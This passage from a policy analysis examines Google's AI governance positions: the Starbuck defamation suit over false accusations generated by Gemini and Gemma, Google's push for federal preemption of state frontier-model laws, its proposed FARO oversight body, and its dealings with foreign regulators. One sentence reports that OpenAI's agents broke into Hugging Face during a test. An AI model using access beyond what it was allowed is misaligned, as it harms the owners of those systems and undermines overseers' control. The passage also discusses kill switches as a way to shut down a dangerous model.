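Starbuck had sued Google for defamation in Delaware on October 22, a week before the hearing. He asked for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesman said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, Gemini's predecessor, that the company had addressed in 2023. But the 22 statements Starbuck based the case on date from August 14 to October 17, 2025. They include invented accusations that he committed sexual assault and abused a fictitious former wife, and a false claim that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg.

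On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) explained that a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove this about the people responsible for the statement.

Erickson's acknowledgment that language models hallucinate would probably not be enough to establish liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI knew its model could produce falsehoods. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that the particular answer about him would probably be false.

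Starbuck has a better argument because he had warned Google about false statements about him. He posted complaints to the company and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024. Google's legal department also received letters he sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. But the court has not seen the letters, and their value depends on which falsehoods they identified and who at Google read them.

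He also relied on answers from Google's AI, which had generated statements that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its statements about itself. The objection is a good one, since a model can hallucinate about itself as easily as about Starbuck. Adams allowed the allegations anyway, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a plaintiff could possibly win.

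The case tests Walker's principle that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. Defamation law forbids knowingly spreading a false accusation of rape, but it developed for writers and editors, who usually know what they are publishing. Google's engineers do not read Gemma's answers before users do. If the law requires proof that someone at Google knew about a particular falsehood, a victim may have little protection before the first complaint.

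Adams allowed the case to proceed to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, but did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. Adams left for later whether Google's warnings about inaccurate answers protect the company. The court also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

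## One federal standard and oversight of frontier models, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. In June 2026, it proposed a new body, called a FARO, to set safety standards for those models and check that developers follow them. Erickson's written testimony from October 2025 did not discuss preemption, oversight of frontier models or foreign AI rules.

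### The March 2025 comments

The Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its formal response (2025) to the National Science Foundation and the White House science office, Google urged the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It argued that differing state rules would slow AI development, and that the federal government should set the rules for these models. It also wanted a national approach to privacy.

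Google did not name any state law it wanted to displace, and "affect" is broad. It clearly covers a law that requires developers to test frontier models. A general consumer protection law also affects a company that sells such a model, but Google probably did not mean to displace those laws, because it wanted rules for particular uses of AI to build on existing ones.

Google proposed mostly voluntary federal measures. The Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary tests for major risks, write security guidelines and help a private testing industry grow. The government would also maintain its own ability to evaluate models in areas where it has special expertise, such as nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Google opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. It also wrote that developers should not be responsible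 for misuse by their customers.

This would have benefited Google because Congress would have stopped states from imposing binding duties on frontier developers, while the main federal tests would have been voluntary.

### The moratorium and the attempts that followed

Congress soon considered a much broader ban, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans put it into a budget bill, then weakened it to try to keep it there. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and applied it only to states that accepted new federal money for broadband. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a defeat the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates to July.

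In its March comments, Google asked for preemption on frontier models together with a national framework. The moratorium, in the institute's words, would have replaced state AI rules "with nothing", so the comments are not evidence that Google supported it. But in August, after the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

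In November, Sundar Pichai said on Fox News Sunday that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and called for a national law, according to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI Law*. The number makes the problem look larger than it was, because most bills never become law. That August, Bloomberg Government had counted five states with significant new AI laws.

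House Republicans were by then considering another attempt to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. By December that attempt was failing too, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI policy framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Google still needed Congress to act.

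### How a FARO would work

By June 2026, Google wanted more than voluntary tests. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* said that recent advances in models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities had shown the need for safeguards on the most advanced models.

Any company that had developed a frontier model would join the FARO. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training took 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Google considers this a poor measure of danger, so NIST or the FARO would quickly replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

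The industry would pay for the FARO, which could then offer salaries high enough to attract AI experts. Some staff could hold security clearances. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google did not say how many of each there would be. A federal agency would supervise the FARO, and Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department.

The checks on a developer would come in stages:

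1. The developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework sets levels of risk and the protections required at each, and explains how the company secures model weights, responds to emergencies and supervises itself.
2. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests to the FARO that it has followed the framework and tested the model properly. If the model advances the state of the art in an area sensitive for national security, the government also gets early access.
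3. Once a year, an independent auditor reviews whether the developer kept to its framework.
4. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, it could also require audits of the models themselves.

If Google finished a version of Gemini that was unusually good at finding security flaws, it would give the government early access, attest that it had done the tests in its framework, and release the model. Months later, when millions of people could already have used the model, an auditor might find that Google had skipped one of those tests. Google could present a plan to fix the problem before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence, so the public might never hear about the skipped test.

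The early audits would also measure each company against its own promises, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audits would still go further than the 2023 pledges, which called for outside testers but not outside checks on whether companies kept their promises.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the plan. Google wrote that the FARO should be able to "identify and enforce" safety measures, and cited existing bodies that make binding rules for their members. But it did not propose fines, or explain whether the FARO could stop a release or what would happen to a company that gave a false attestation.

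### What would happen to California's and New York's laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's law applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Google.

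| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Google's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer must publish one | Developer must publish one | Developer must publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Response plan and reporting, with no deadline given |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, with a confidential report |

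SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which Google's paper does not mention. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

Google's 2025 request would displace both laws because both regulate frontier developers. It would also displace Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028.

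The 2026 paper is less clear. Google wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security. The paper does not mention preemption or name a state law, which leaves open whether states could add requirements of their own or would have no role.

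If Congress replaced both laws with Google's plan as written, people in California and New York would gain annual audits but lose the fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Californians would also lose the whistleblower protections. Congress could include those deadlines and protections in a federal law, but Google did not ask it to.

For everyday AI, Google proposed that federal law require chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person, filter out sexual content for children and direct users who ask about suicide to crisis services. It also wanted AI services to watermark the images, video and audio they generate. Here too, Google did not explain whether a state could impose stricter requirements.

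### Walker's case and the FINRA comparison

Walker defended the plan in a July 2026 podcast, Frazier and Walker's *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (2026). He argued that models improve every few months, while a law can stay fixed for years, and that a private body could update its standards faster and hire better experts than a government agency could. The body would supplement the government's classified testing, not replace it. Demis Hassabis also called for U.S.-led oversight that month, according to MediaPost's *Google DeepMind CEO Calls For U.S.-Led AI Oversight* (2026).

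Google mainly compares a FARO to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerages. FINRA is funded by its members and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can fine or expel a brokerage, but Google was vague about this kind of power for a FARO.

FINRA has thousands of member firms, few of which matter much to its budget, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. Google could be one of the FARO's largest funders, with a seat on its board and former Google employees on its staff. That dependence would make it hard for the FARO to be tough on Google.

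Kevin Frazier, the host, raised the concern that large companies would use the FARO to keep out competitors. He also said that the SEC has tightened its control over FINRA and that a FARO could likewise become a slow government agency. Walker agreed that these were the right questions and said a FARO should learn from similar bodies about boards and incentives, but he did not propose a specific protection against either danger.

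The podcast came shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Frazier asked why Congress should not require a kill switch, a way to shut down a dangerous model. Walker replied that the goal was to build models safe enough never to need one. That is a sensible goal, but a kill switch is still worth having in case a model turns out to be dangerous.

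### Gondwe's criticism

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objected to how Google divides AI risks. Under Google's plan, a new regulator would handle cyberattacks and biological weapons, while everyday AI would mostly fall under existing laws. Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, argued that those laws depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible, and that many harms from AI do not fit that pattern.

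One of his examples is the decline of local news, which Cantwell had raised with Erickson. Chatbot summaries can take readers and advertising away from a newspaper without clearly copying any article. Another example is a workplace where software ranks job applicants, assigns shifts and recommends whom to fire. Each decision may look minor and legal, but together they give managers more power and leave workers less able to challenge it.

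These examples show a gap in Google's plan. The plan does not leave everyday AI entirely to old laws, since it includes new federal duties on chatbots and watermarks. Existing law is better suited to false accusations about particular people, like those Gemma generated, though Starbuck's lawsuit shows that even those cases are difficult.

The division is also less clear than Google suggests, because a company can sell the same frontier model to a security firm and put it in a chatbot that teenagers use. The FARO would check whether the model could help with a cyberattack, while other regulators would have to deal with its effect on teenagers, even if both problems came from the same training.

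Gondwe also worried about the FARO's independence. Google wants the FARO's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", which would give a company an argument against any delay. Gondwe proposed a board with a public-interest majority, mandatory industry fees with an independent administrator, public summaries of audits, and limits on people moving between the FARO and the companies it oversees. Google could accept all of these and still have the fast, expert body that Walker described.

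### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress in September 2025 to act promptly on a national framework, according to the institute's *Testimony in Review*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group, wrote that preemption would in principle spare small companies high compliance costs, reduce legal confusion for businesses and consumers, and help American developers compete abroad.

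The cost to small companies is a good reason to preempt some state AI laws, but a weak reason to preempt those on frontier models. New York's frontier model law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Its deadline for reporting incidents doesn't conflict with California's, since a company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Preemption would help more where one state requires something that another forbids.

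A better argument for a single federal standard is that one state's rules can affect people who have no vote there. A company usually cannot build one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a strict California rule can change what Texans get. Google's point about national security also fits this argument, because national security is a federal responsibility.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. The Tech Policy Press article credits states with leading on privacy, online safety and AI over the past decade. If Congress displaces state laws and then lets its own become outdated, nobody else can update the rules.

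The White House later published a framework calling for broad preemption, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Trump Administration AI Plan Would Preempt State Laws*. Just Security, a law and policy publication, objected that the proposal relies on terms such as "undue burden", which have no settled meaning in preemption law. Companies could spend years in court finding out which state laws had survived, without the certainty they wanted from preemption.

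Congress could also take a middle course, such as the conditional preemption, federal baselines or waivers that Hung (2026) considers in a law journal article. Under conditional preemption, a state can usually keep its own program if the program meets federal standards. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline as long as its law was at least as strict as the federal one. Google would still face differences between states, but no state would have to give up a working law for a weaker federal one.

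In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Democrats had won both houses in November and would take control in January, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) said strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would need Trump's signature. Google's best chance of overriding state rules may therefore be a federal law with stricter duties than it proposed in 2025.

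### Google's dealings abroad

Google also wants fewer separate national rules. In its March 2025 comments, it asked the US government to oppose "restrictive foreign AI barriers" and to promote testing by a developer's home government. Other countries would accept the results, so an American company would not have to repeat the tests in each market. The 2026 paper applies the same idea to the FARO, whose approval of a model would count automatically in countries that had agreed to recognize it.

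This would save money and help countries with few AI experts. But Gondwe pointed out that a regulator focused on American security might pay little attention to how well a model works in African languages, or to a country's dependence on foreign cloud services. Frazier asked Walker whether other countries would trust a system so rooted in the United States. Walker answered that the work could proceed in the United States and abroad at the same time, through international standards bodies.

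Google has accepted some foreign rules despite its objections. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice lets them show that they comply. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google announced that it would sign the code and described the final version as better than the first. It remained concerned that the act and the code could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law. Reisinger (2026) reported in *Google's Kent Walker Talks AI, Competition, Digital Regulation* that in early 2026 Walker was still pressing European leaders to streamline regulation.

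Google did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China and Meta did not sign it either. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google's absence does not show that it opposes outside checks, because it made similar promises at the White House in 2023 and its FARO plan includes outside audits.
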